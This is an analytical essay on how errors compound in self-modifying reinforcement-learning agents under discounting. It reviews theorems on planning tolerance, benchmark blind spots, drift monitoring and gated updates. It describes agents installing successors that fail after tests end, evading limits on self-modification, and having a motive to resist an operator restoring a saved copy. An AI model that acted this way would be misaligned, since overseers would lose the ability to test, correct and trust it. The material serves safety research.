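For ε = 0.01, this is 17% of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 and 99.5% at γ = 0.99. The formula may overstate the worst case by up to a factor of two, but losses can still be large. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. Careful handling never breaks it and rough handling has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step, but the agent believes the chance is 1% either way. If the agent always handles the machine roughly, it loses 15% of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 and 66% at γ = 0.99. Steeper discounting reduces the harm here because the agent relies less on distant forecasts.

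The fourth error is the mistaken discount factor, whose worst case depends on the ratio of the agent's half-life to the true one. For comparison, the table uses a true factor of 0.999 and sets ε = 0.01 for the other errors, although ε measures something different in each row. It gives the bounds as shares of the maximum value:

| Source of error | γ = 0.9, step 1 | γ = 0.9, step 100 | γ = 0.99, step 1 | γ = 0.99, step 100 |
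|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.1% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Wrong rewards | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong beliefs | 17% | 17% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong discount factor | 99% | 99% | 87% | 87% |

Imperfect choice does the least damage at first, and it is the only error whose damage can grow.

The other errors stay constant because a perfect optimizer's tolerance ε is zero, so ε/γ^(t−1) is zero at every step. The successors it installs inherit its mistaken goals, beliefs or discount factor, but they add no new mistakes.

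Two agents can therefore start with the same worst-case loss and later have very different ones. At γ = 0.9, a perfect optimizer that misjudges rewards by up to 0.0005 can lose at most 0.01, and the same limit applies to an agent that judges rewards correctly but has a tolerance of 0.01. From step 67 on, the perfect optimizer can still lose at most 0.01, while the agent with the tolerance can lose the full 10.

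The evidence for the constant errors is also broader. Tětek and colleagues show that these errors do substantial harm even when their direction is random. In a simple environment with randomly misjudged rewards, the average loss is a quarter of the worst case, and for random errors of belief it can be a sixteenth of the upper bound. They prove no such average for imperfect choice, where the exponential growth comes from a worst case in which every policy in the series is exactly the wrong one to install.

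### Who loses when the agent deteriorates

The agent that stops earning reward at step 67 loses only 0.1% of the maximum value, as it calculates value at the first step. If people really did discount at 0.9, they would have little reason to object to that loss when they switched the agent on. Tětek and colleagues concede this, but they consider the deterioration serious if designers care about the long run and discount only for convenience.

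If the true factor is 0.99, an agent that takes the same 66 good steps and then earns nothing loses 52% of the maximum value, again counted from the first step. If the true factor is 0.999, it loses 94%. A perfect optimizer with γ = 0.9 would lose nothing in this environment, because action 1 is best at any discount factor. Steep discounting does harm here only because it makes the failure look small enough to fall within the agent's tolerance.

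People who share the agent's discount factor of 0.9 may also object if they are still around at step 67, because counting from that step, they lose everything. Exponential preferences are time-consistent, so these people would prefer continued reward at both step 1 and step 67. But the tolerance is not time-consistent. A failure that is within a tolerance of 0.01 at step 1 exceeds it at step 67, because by then the failure counts about a thousand times as much.

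### Could a fixed policy fail in the same way?

An agent can stop earning at step 67 without modifying itself. A policy in this model can depend on the whole history, so a single fixed policy can take action 1 for the first 66 steps and action 0 from then on. Its loss is 0.0096 measured from the start and 10 measured from step 67, the same as the self-modifying agent's.

Game theorists encountered this problem earlier. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) distinguishes two ways of checking that a player is always within ε of the best strategy. One, used by Roy Radner in 1980, discounts any missed gain back to the start of the game. The other measures the gain at the moment the player could still make it. The two tests are identical without discounting. In one of the paper's examples, a single player can continue forever at no cost or quit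 at a cost of 1. The player follows a fixed strategy of continuing for 44 periods and then quitting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this strategy passes Radner's test because the cost is worth only 0.0097 at the start, but it fails the other test for any ε below 1.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deliberately uses the same construction for problems in which the probabilities are uncertain. The best policy may depend on the entire history, so the paper constructs a policy that follows it for a limited number of steps and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. If the first stretch is long enough, this policy's value is within ε of the best.

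A loose standard for late behaviour allows bad behaviour but does not cause it. Mailath and colleagues also consider two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting in the final round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, full cooperation passes Radner's test if the game has at least 45 rounds, because the gain of 1 from defecting in the final round is then worth less than 0.01 when discounted to the first round. Under the stricter test, the players have to defect in every round.

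These examples undermine the contrast Tětek and colleagues draw. According to their final theorem, which covers agents with all four kinds of error, the error from imperfect choice can grow if the agent modifies itself but stays at ε if it can't. In both cases the theorem requires only that the agent start out as an ε-optimizer. For agents that can't modify themselves, they assert without argument in the proof that the guarantee "stays the same", but the fixed policy that fails at step 67 is a counterexample.

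One can repair the theorem by requiring the fixed agent to be within ε of the best at every step. But a self-modifying agent that met this requirement wouldn't deteriorate either. The agent in the extreme case already violates the requirement at step 2, when its shortfall rises to 0.0106. So as the theorems stand, the difference between the two agents comes from the different requirements placed on them.

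We should still expect the standards to differ in practice, because engineers rarely write out a policy for every possible history. They build a planner that works out a new choice at each step, and its accuracy comes from that procedure. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 each choice is at most 0.001 worse than the best, assuming perfect choices afterwards. The total loss from any step on, whether step 1 or step 1,000, is then at most 0.001/(1−γ) = 0.01, provided the planner is still running.

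Self-modification can remove the agent's planner. The agent estimates that it would lose only 0.00027 by accepting a program that works for 100 steps and then earns nothing. That error is smaller than the ones the agent routinely makes, but once it accepts the program, it has no planner to detect the approaching failure. A planner that stayed in place would compare its options again at step 101 and keep earning.

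Self-modification can also let an agent count steps. In standard Markov decision problems, researchers often look for a policy that depends only on the current state. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) calls such a policy ε-optimal only if it is within ε of the best from every state. Unless the state includes a clock, the policy acts the same way in a given state at step 67 as at step 1, so its guarantee holds at every step. In the extreme case, each numbered policy is even simpler, because it ignores the history. But the agent moves to the next policy at every step, so its behavior can still depend on how many steps have passed. An agent restricted to one of these policies could not have failed at a predetermined step.

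The theorem therefore gives the clearest warning about agents whose reliability depends on a procedure they can replace. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that when a system revises its own method of improvement, and the revised method will select later successors, developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old method. The survey includes the results of Everitt and colleagues and of Tětek and colleagues in the formal work on this problem, but leaves open how well such guarantees last through long sequences of updates to systems built on language models.

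## What could slow or stop the deterioration

The agent that stops earning at step 67 depends on several unfavourable assumptions. Tětek and colleagues list them so that others can relax them, but have done only part of that work themselves:

| Assumption | Alternative | What Tětek and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are as harmful as possible | Random errors | Analysed them for misjudged rewards and wrong beliefs, proposed studying them for imperfect choice |
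| The agent can modify itself in any way at any time | Limited power to self-modify | Noted that their upper bound still holds, left open whether a better one exists |
| Rewards don't depend on self-modification | Rewards that penalise it | Proposed only |
| Nobody corrects the agent | Outside correction | Proposed only |
| The future is endless and discounted | A fixed number of steps, all counted in full | Proposed only |

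Simple calculations in their model suggest what to expect in the open cases.

### Random errors

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can install the program that works for 100 steps and then earns nothing. The program is worse than the current one by 0.00027, but the agent's estimate of the difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the agent will install the program about 40% of the time. Given ten such chances, with a fresh error each time, it will almost certainly install the program.

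Random errors are much less dangerous if the new program reconsiders its successor at every step. Thirty steps before the failure, the agent values the coming loss at 0.42, over 400 times its typical error, so it will switch to something better. In the worst case, every successor errs in the same direction, which random errors rarely do. Tětek and colleagues suspect that losses would grow similarly under many realistic kinds of error, but this is doubtful for agents that keep their planners.

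They also ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. They doubt this knowledge would necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would contain errors too. A fixed rule needs less reasoning, though. If the agent changed programs only when it estimated a gain of at least 0.005, it would install the failing program less than once in ten million chances.

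### Limits and penalties

Limiting how often an agent can modify itself does little good, because a single bad replacement is enough to cause the deterioration. Limiting what it can install helps only if the limit excludes the harmful programs. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that can change only their goals and then act optimally for whichever goal they have. Such an agent could still adopt the goal of taking action 1 for 66 steps and action 0 from then on. Pursuing that goal perfectly would make it fail at step 67, just like the agent in the extreme case. An agent may also get around a limit indirectly.

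A penalty works better, but only for an agent that makes a fresh decision at every step. If each modification subtracts one full reward, an agent whose errors are around 0.001 won't accept that loss for a program with no benefits. Theorem 7, however, requires only that the agent's plan look good at step 1, where later penalties are discounted just as later rewards are. With γ = 0.9, incurring the penalty at step 67 and losing all reward from step 68 onwards lowers the plan's value at step 1 by 0.0096. This is within a tolerance of 0.01, so the penalty postpones the failure by one step.

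The penalty also blocks useful changes. An improvement of 0.05 per step is worth about 5 at γ = 0.99, but an agent with γ = 0.9 would value it at about 0.5, less than the penalty, and refuse it. To apply the penalty, designers would also need to detect every modification, including indirect ones. Tětek and colleagues point out that if the agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define which actions count as self-modification.

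### Outside correction

Each time an operator restores a saved copy of the agent's initial policy, the bound on the loss resets to ε, provided the copy is as accurate then as it was at the start. To keep the bound from growing more than tenfold, the operator must restore the copy every 22 steps at γ = 0.9, every 230 steps at γ = 0.99 and about every 2,300 steps at γ = 0.999.

The operator needs to restore the saved copy of the agent on a schedule because, as in the extreme case, the agent's rewards may show no sign of deterioration. Restoring the copy discards any useful changes the agent has made, and any irreversible damage in the world remains. The operator must also be able to carry out the restoration, even though the agent may have a motive to resist.

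### A finite horizon without discounting

If an agent counts every reward up to step T in full and ignores later rewards, a future loss counts as much at step 1 as when it happens. The argument behind Theorem 7 then limits the expected loss from any step onward to at most ε, so the bound doesn't grow over time. With T = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1% of the maximum total reward, the agent can lose one step's full reward in expectation. It could fail at the final step or run a 1 in 1,000 risk of earning nothing.

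This protection ends at step T. If T is 1,000, the agent rates a program that works for 1,000 steps and then causes a disaster as highly as one that keeps working, so the agent might install the disastrous program even if the agent made no errors.

### Requiring a proof

Another approach is to make each modification pass a test before the agent adopts it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest test, which requires a proof that making the modification now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for a rewrite and a proof that it passes the test. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own code. When the search succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the proof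 searcher.

A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone can still adopt any rewrite it finds later. Before it accepts a rewrite, it must therefore prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal.

The proof requirement removes the tolerance ε, because the machine can't prove that a program is better when it is 0.00027 worse. Schmidhuber's usual utility function also sums rewards over the machine's lifetime without discounting, so a failure after 100 steps counts in full if the machine is still running then.

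A proof can't correct a mistaken utility function, though. Suppose the current program will earn 0.999 at the next step and 1 at every later step, while a replacement will earn 1 for 100 steps and then nothing. If someone gave the machine a discount factor of 0.9, switching would gain 0.001 and lose 0.00027 in discounted value, so the machine could prove the rewrite was an improvement. It couldn't easily repair the discount factor either. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving the change useful according to its present one.

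The larger practical problem is finding proofs at all. The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because the search would take too long. Engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved, which counts against Schmidhuber's argument that this limit shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much without a proof either.

### Tests on benchmarks

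*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but drops the requirement to prove that a change is useful. It evaluates coding agents that rewrite their own code, using SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, say that such systems have improved their benchmark scores without a proof requirement.

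A 100-step benchmark gives those steps full weight and everything later none. Testers who rely on it are using a discount function with a 100-step horizon, whatever discount function the agent has. This suggests that a test of near-term performance neglects later failures, as steep discounting does. The benchmark is worse in one respect, because it gives a failure after 100 steps no weight, while an agent with γ = 0.9 gives it a tiny weight that the agent would notice if it were accurate enough.

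Repeating the benchmark doesn't help if each run restarts the program, since the program then has another 100 good steps. Testers would have to examine the running copy, with whatever memory it has built up. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents whose behaviour gets worse over long interactions, although nobody retrains the models. The paper attributes this to feedback through shared memory and calls it implicit self-modification, so a test that clears the memory first could miss the decline.

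Benchmarks can also miss small declines. On 500 tasks with a pass rate near 50%, the score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a change that makes the agent 1% worse will often pass. Fifty such changes would lower the agent's performance by about 40%. Testers could detect the decline much sooner by comparing every version with the original instead of only with the one before.

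### When an agent outgrows its data

Wang and colleagues identify a way for an agent to deteriorate that doesn't depend on discounting. Their agent learns from data by choosing a predictor from some family, and it can also change the family. A predictor chosen from a richer family fits the existing data better but may do worse on new data, because it can fit noise.

They measure a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. For instance, a straight line can divide three suitably placed points on a plane into any two groups, but this isn't possible for any set of four points, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3.

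The main theorem concerns distribution-free learning, in which a known amount of data is enough however the data are distributed. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family of predictors separately isn't enough, because a family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but 1,024 such families can together label ten examples in every possible way. An earlier version of the paper limited the families separately, and the current version corrects this.

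An agent can lose the guarantee through a series of changes that each look reasonable. If it can always find a slightly richer family that fits its data at least as well, and its utility function gives any bonus for capacity, it will keep switching to richer families without limit. Even without the bonus, it can still drift toward richer families unless someone sets a cap.

Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if it passes two gates:

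1. The error on a separate validation set must fall by more than 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V allows for sampling error and τ is a chosen margin.
2. The new family must lie within a set of predictors whose capacity is limited, and someone must fix that set before looking at the validation data.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If τ is 0.01, an agent whose error rate starts at 30% and cannot fall below 10% can accept at most 20 changes.

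The first gate needs a lot of data. If we ignore a constant in the formula, an agent with a capacity limit of 100 needs about a million validation examples to bring 2ε_V down to 0.02. With less data, it will reject many real improvements.

The earlier version of the paper also tested the rule on artificial data, with 150 training examples and 35% of the labels flipped at random. One learner accepted any richer family that didn't increase its training loss, and ended with a test loss of 0.409. The learner with two gates stopped after a few changes and ended with 0.350. The current version contains no experiments.

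The remedies for this kind of decay differ from those for steep discounting. An agent that discounts steeply may forecast a failure correctly and accept it because it counts for little. Wang and colleagues' agent accepts a harmful change because its data make the change look good, and raising γ wouldn't correct that. A cap on capacity wouldn't stop an agent from installing a simple program that fails after 100 steps. The first gate would catch this program only if the validation data included step 101.

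The guarantee also assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. An agent that acts in the world changes what it observes next, so a guarantee for such an agent would need a different proof. The gates are useful only if the agent can't remove them. Wang and colleagues require that the agent either be unable to change the gates or be able to make only changes that keep the capacity limit.

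The same researchers later applied the idea to human correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They propose a "learnability floor", a rule that the agent must reject any change that would leave a fixed set of corrections with too little effect on it. In a small study, they trained one classifier up to a set budget and another well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the same corrections improved the first by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The reported spreads around those improvements, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times larger than the difference between them, so this is very weak evidence that extra training makes a system harder to correct.

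### Measuring drift in current agents

*SEABench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that self-modification can do harm. It tests personal assistants built on language models on 48 long sequences of tasks. The assistants can rewrite their instructions, tools and memory management, and the researchers pair each one with one that can't. Self-modification increased the number of completed tasks, but often led to safety failures that the paired assistant didn't have. A developer who measured only task completion would have approved those changes. The researchers also found that monitoring the assistants' written reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

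The pairing makes it likely that self-modification caused the failures. It doesn't show whether the assistants failed to foresee the harm or gave it too little weight, so the results don't test the theory about discounting.

*SAHOO* (2026) proposes stopping a system when it has drifted too far. It combines several measures of change into a Goal Drift Index and applies the index to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The process stops if the index passes a threshold, if the risk of getting worse is too high, or if a cycle preserves none of the required constraints. It also stops when quality has barely changed for three cycles in a row.

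The researchers set these thresholds using human judgements of drift and data from three improvement cycles per task. Three cycles is a short baseline for detecting slow exponential growth. If each cycle corresponded to one step for an agent with γ = 0.99, the bound in Theorem 7 would rise by about 3% over three cycles, though it would double every 69 cycles.

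## Choosing a discount rate for an agent that makes errors

An agent that made no errors should use the true discount factor, γ\*. But designers rarely know γ\*, and an agent with an inaccurate world model can sometimes serve the true preferences better by using a smaller factor.

### Inferring a discount function from behaviour

If designers know which rewards a person cares about, the person's choices reveal something about how they discount. Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards, and nothing now with a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth γ/(1−γ), so anyone who prefers the second has a γ above 1/2.

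*What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, extends this reasoning to any environment with finitely many states. Its algorithm compares the policy a person follows with every policy that differs from it in a single state, and finds the discount factors at which each alternative is exactly as good as the person's policy. These mark the ends of the ranges in which the person's policy is optimal. The algorithm can ignore policies that differ in several states because Richard Smallwood proved in 1966 that the optimal policy changes in one state at a time as the discount factor rises.

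A person's policy may reveal very little about their discount factor γ once we allow for modest human error. In a four-state example, a certain policy is optimal for every γ from 0.91 up. If the person's policy only has to achieve 90% of the best possible value, the same policy fits every γ from 0.09 up.

Watching the same agent in different environments helps to estimate its discount rate. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated an agent with γ = 0.9 and changed its rewards and transition probabilities 20 times. In environments with 10 to 100 states, the ranges of γ that fitted all of its policies were at worst 0.87 to 0.91, or a half-life between 5.0 and 7.3 steps. This is accurate enough to be useful, but the agent always acted optimally, and the researchers knew its rewards and saw what it would do in every state, which is more information than anyone has about a person.

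Designers usually have to infer the rewards too. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what an observer who already knows a person's discount function can infer about that person's rewards from their behaviour. The results are discouraging for designers who want an agent to pursue a person's goals without copying the person's impatience.

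Suppose a person gives tomorrow's rewards half weight and chooses between reward A today and reward B tomorrow. They choose imperfectly, so how often they pick A reveals how much more they value it. Say that this difference is 1. Many pairs of rewards fit:

| Reward A (today) | Reward B (tomorrow) | Values to the person | Values if tomorrow has weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1.8 |
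| 6 | 10 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 9 |

An agent that gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 should take A in the first case and B in the second. But the person behaves the same way in both cases, so the agent cannot learn which case it is in from any amount of further data on this choice.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. It arises whenever two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. In that case, for any set of rewards, another set produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The theorem covers only one environment at a time, and Skalse and Abate cite work showing that observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

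An observer also has to guess how people deal with changes of mind. In another example from the paper, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefit one step later has a utility of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth 1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 once the person reaches the gym. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it and goes home, and a foresighted person doesn't buy it. An observer who sees someone not buy a membership can't tell whether they expect to give up or don't want to exercise.

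### Discounting that varies with the situation

The true preferences may not have a single discount factor to find. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the form that rational preferences over time must take from seven axioms. Four are standard axioms of choice under uncertainty. The other three are:

- Two policies are equally good if they lead to the same course of events.
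- The agent ranks its later plans the same way before and after it takes an action.
- What happens after the first n steps matters less and less as n grows.

These axioms lead to a formula for the utility of taking action a in situation s:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected utility of what follows)

Γ acts as a discount factor, but it can depend on the situation and the action. It can be above 1 at some steps, provided the agent discounts in the long run. The axioms allow ordinary exponential discounting but don't require it.

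Pitis uses the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever to show why this extra freedom might be needed. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes make staying on the middle path worth −20 and staying on the high path worth −30, which reverses their true order. The same reversal occurs at every fixed γ below 1.

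A designer can still use a fixed γ to get the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. But that reward function may rank the other policies wrongly. A perfect optimizer would still choose the best policy, but an agent that overlooked the low path would prefer the worse of the other two.

### When a wrong discount function works better

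Even a discount function that designers know exactly may be the wrong one to build into an agent. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, consider an AI system that nudges people towards a distant goal, such as completing their physical therapy. The system has to predict when someone will give in to a nearer temptation. The simulated people discount hyperbolically with steepness κ, but the system can model them as exponential discounters with

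γ = 1/(1 + κ)

This exponential model gives a reward one step away the correct weight and later rewards too little. The system therefore sometimes expects people to give in when they wouldn't, but never the reverse. Suppose κ = 1, a distraction is available now and a goal worth 1 is two steps away. The person values the goal at 1/3, so they need a nudge only if the distraction is worth more than that. The model gives the goal a value of 1/4, so the system also nudges people needlessly when the distraction is worth between 1/4 and 1/3. Another common approximation, γ = e^(−κ), gives the goal a value of 0.14 and leads to more needless nudges.

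Moore and colleagues proved this guarantee for environments without chance, then ran simulations in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. The hyperbolic model performed as well as possible when the system knew how actions led from one state to another, but the exponential model did better when the system had to learn this from experience. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, but its remaining errors made the system miss more of the nudges people needed. The hyperbolic model also took far more computation.

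The comparison isn't completely fair to the hyperbolic model. The system with the exponential model assumed that a nudge would remove all of a person's impatience, while the one with the hyperbolic model used the nudge's true, smaller effect. The first assumption favours nudging, which could explain part of the result. The simulations also left out people who change their minds partway through a plan.

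### Why a lower factor can serve a longer aim

A similar trade-off arises when an agent chooses for itself and its model is least reliable about the distant future. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 and the agent can have a reward of 0.3 now or 1 in ten steps. The choice has no other effects, but the agent's model, learned from limited data, wrongly predicts that the options will differ in reward by 0.1 per step from step 100 onwards. This error is equally likely to favour either option.

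By the true weights, waiting is worth 0.90 and taking the 0.3 is worth 0.30, so the agent should wait. What it does depends on its own γ:

| Agent's γ | Advantage of waiting, from the two real rewards | Size of the imaginary difference | What the agent does | Average loss at γ\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.00 | takes the 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.01 | waits | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 3.66 | waits half the time | 0.30 |

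The agent waits for the reward it correctly predicts if γ is between about 0.887 and 0.978. If γ is lower, the agent is too impatient to wait. If γ is higher, an error about the distant future can outweigh what the agent knows about the next ten steps. An agent that uses the true discount factor does worse than one that discounts much more steeply.

In their 2015 paper on planning horizons, Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that captures both effects. Write H for the agent's horizon 1/(1−γ) and H\* for the true horizon 1/(1−γ\*). The agent has tried every action n times in every state, and it plans as if the frequencies it saw were the true probabilities. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

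loss ≤ (H\* − H) + 2H² · √( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n) )

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at the agent's γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The first term, the gap between the two maximum values, falls as the agent's horizon H gets longer. The second term comes from model errors and grows with H², because an error can change the estimated value of the next state by up to H and can recur over about H steps.

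P also grows with γ. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the data. A more patient agent has more policies to choose from and is more likely to pick one because of a chance pattern in its data. This is overfitting, and Jiang and colleagues treat the horizon as a way to control it. Their experiments confirmed that a horizon shorter than the true one can produce better policies when the agent estimates its model from data.

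The bound can be worked out for a small problem with ten states, two actions, γ\* = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If P is set to its largest possible value, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the best choice of γ depends on the amount of data as follows:

| Trials of each action in each state | γ with the lowest bound | Bound at that γ | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 84.8 | 165 |
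| 272,000 | 0.98 | 75 | 100 |
| 1,090,000 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

The loss here can never exceed 100, so the bound is almost uninformative until the agent has hundreds of thousands of trials for each action. It explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but it is much too loose to set γ in practice. Designers would do better to try several discount factors and use γ\* to compare the resulting policies on fresh data. The comparison has to run long enough to include the later rewards that a shorter horizon leaves out.

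Experiments with a trained planner show the same pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment and, at every step, searches for a good short sequence of actions. When the length of the search was varied without changing the model, the best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6, and planning took several times as long. The agent used a cutoff instead of steeper discounting, but errors that accumulated in the model again limited the benefit of looking further ahead.

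The best horizon can also vary within a single environment, because an agent may know some parts of it well and others hardly at all. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an agent to estimate how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and to plan less far ahead where they build up faster. The agent learned more efficiently than agents that used no model or a standard model-based method. Its varying horizon resembles the varying discount in Pitis's formula, but the horizon varies because of the agent's ignorance rather than anyone's preferences.

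### Adding up the errors

Real agents can have several kinds of error at once. Theorem 14 of Tětek and colleagues tries to bound their combined effect by adding the separate bounds. Suppose an agent starts with a tolerance of ε₁ for imperfect choices, misjudges rewards by up to ε₂ and has an error of up to ε₃ in its beliefs. According to the theorem, its expected loss from step t on is at most the sum of four terms:

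| Source of error | Term in the sum |
|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | min( ε₁/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ) |
| Wrong rewards | 2ε₂/(1−γ) |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε₃)) |
| Wrong discount factor | the exact worst case for an impatient perfect optimizer |

The proof starts with a perfect agent, adds one flaw at a time, bounds the loss of value at each stage, and sums the bounds. But the discounting term measures loss with the true factor γ\*, while the other three terms use the agent's own γ. Tětek and colleagues warn that values at different discount factors are comparable only as shares of the maximum.

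The mismatch makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 when the true discount factor is 0.99, and it can choose either full reward for six steps and then nothing, or nothing for six steps and then full reward forever. With γ = 0.9, the second option is better by 0.63, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.63 may choose the first. With the true factor, that choice loses 88.3, which is more than the theorem's limit of 87.8 (87.2 for discounting plus 0.63 for imperfect choice).

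The violation is small. In the worst case, the extra loss falls on step 7, which has a weight of 0.53 under the agent's discount factor and 0.94 under the true one, so each unit of loss there counts 1.77 times as much as the agent thinks. In general, multiplying the first three terms by (γ\*/γ)^(k−1) repairs the bound, where k is the agent's half-life rounded up to a whole step. The agent gives step k more than half weight and no true weight exceeds 1, so this multiplier is always below 2 and doubling the three terms is enough.

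A simpler repair is to replace the discounting term with the gap H\* − H from the bound of Jiang and colleagues, so that the other terms need no multiplier. The argument for that gap also covers imperfect choices, so a policy within ε of the best under the agent's weights is within ε plus the gap of the best under the true weights. In the six-step example this gives a bound of 90.6, which is slightly looser but correct.

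Neither repair fixes a second problem, which affects agents that can modify themselves. The term for imperfect choice limits the agent's average loss under its own beliefs, while Theorem 14 averages over the true probabilities. Suppose γ and γ\* are both 0.9, and an agent earns full reward until a certain signal appears, then installs a program that earns nothing. The agent thinks the signal has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each step, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The agent therefore expects to lose less than 0.0001 by following this plan, which is within a tolerance of 0.001. By step 50 the signal has appeared with probability 39%, so the agent's average loss is 3.9, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1.8.

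The repaired sum therefore holds for perfect optimizers with mistaken rewards, beliefs and discount factors. It also holds for an imperfect agent that stays within its tolerance in every situation it can reach, with ε₁ as the term for imperfect choice. If an agent's tolerance applies only at the start and its beliefs are wrong, the theorem gives no sound guarantee about later steps.

### Which errors justify a lower factor

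Tětek and colleagues remark that adjusting the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee. This is still true after the repair. The table shows the bound for a perfect optimizer with correct rewards, a true factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 in its beliefs:

| Agent's γ | Wrong-beliefs term | Sum as printed in Theorem 14 | Repaired sum, using the gap H\* − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 91.7 |
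| 0.95 | 6.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 |
| 0.975 | 22.4 | 74.3 | 82.4 |
| 0.98 | 32.9 | 74.6 | 82.9 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The guarantee is best when γ is about 0.976, which gives the agent a horizon of 42 steps instead of the true 100. For small errors of belief, the best horizon is roughly 0.41 divided by the size of the error. If the error is below about 0.004, this is longer than the true horizon, so the agent should use γ\*. These figures describe the worst case, and even the best guarantee allows the agent to lose 82% of the maximum.

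Misjudged rewards don't justify a lower γ. Their term in the sum is 2ε₂H, so the total is H\* − (1 − 2ε₂)H. This falls as H rises towards H\*, as long as the agent misjudges each reward by less than half the full range. An error about rewards affects every step equally, and ignoring later steps doesn't make the agent better at judging earlier ones.

If an agent can modify itself, the fact that it chooses imperfectly is a reason to raise γ. Suppose designers lower γ from 0.99 to 0.975 to protect against errors of belief, and the agent has a tolerance of 0.01 that applies only at the start. The agent could then have lost everything through self-modification by step 329 instead of step 918. Lowering γ therefore protects the agent against a bad model but also leaves it more exposed to a bad successor. Designers who want a short planning horizon could avoid this by not letting the agent choose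 its successors, or by judging successors with a discount factor closer to γ\*.

### Discount factors in trained systems

Two well-known game-playing systems varied the discount factor, γ, during training. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for the video game Dota 2. The system acted about 7.5 times a second, so this lengthened the discounting half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020 for 57 Atari games, learned 32 policies with different discount factors and different incentives to explore. A separate rule chose among them based on their recent game scores. The designers judged both systems by wins or game scores, so γ was a means to an aim that involved little or no discounting.

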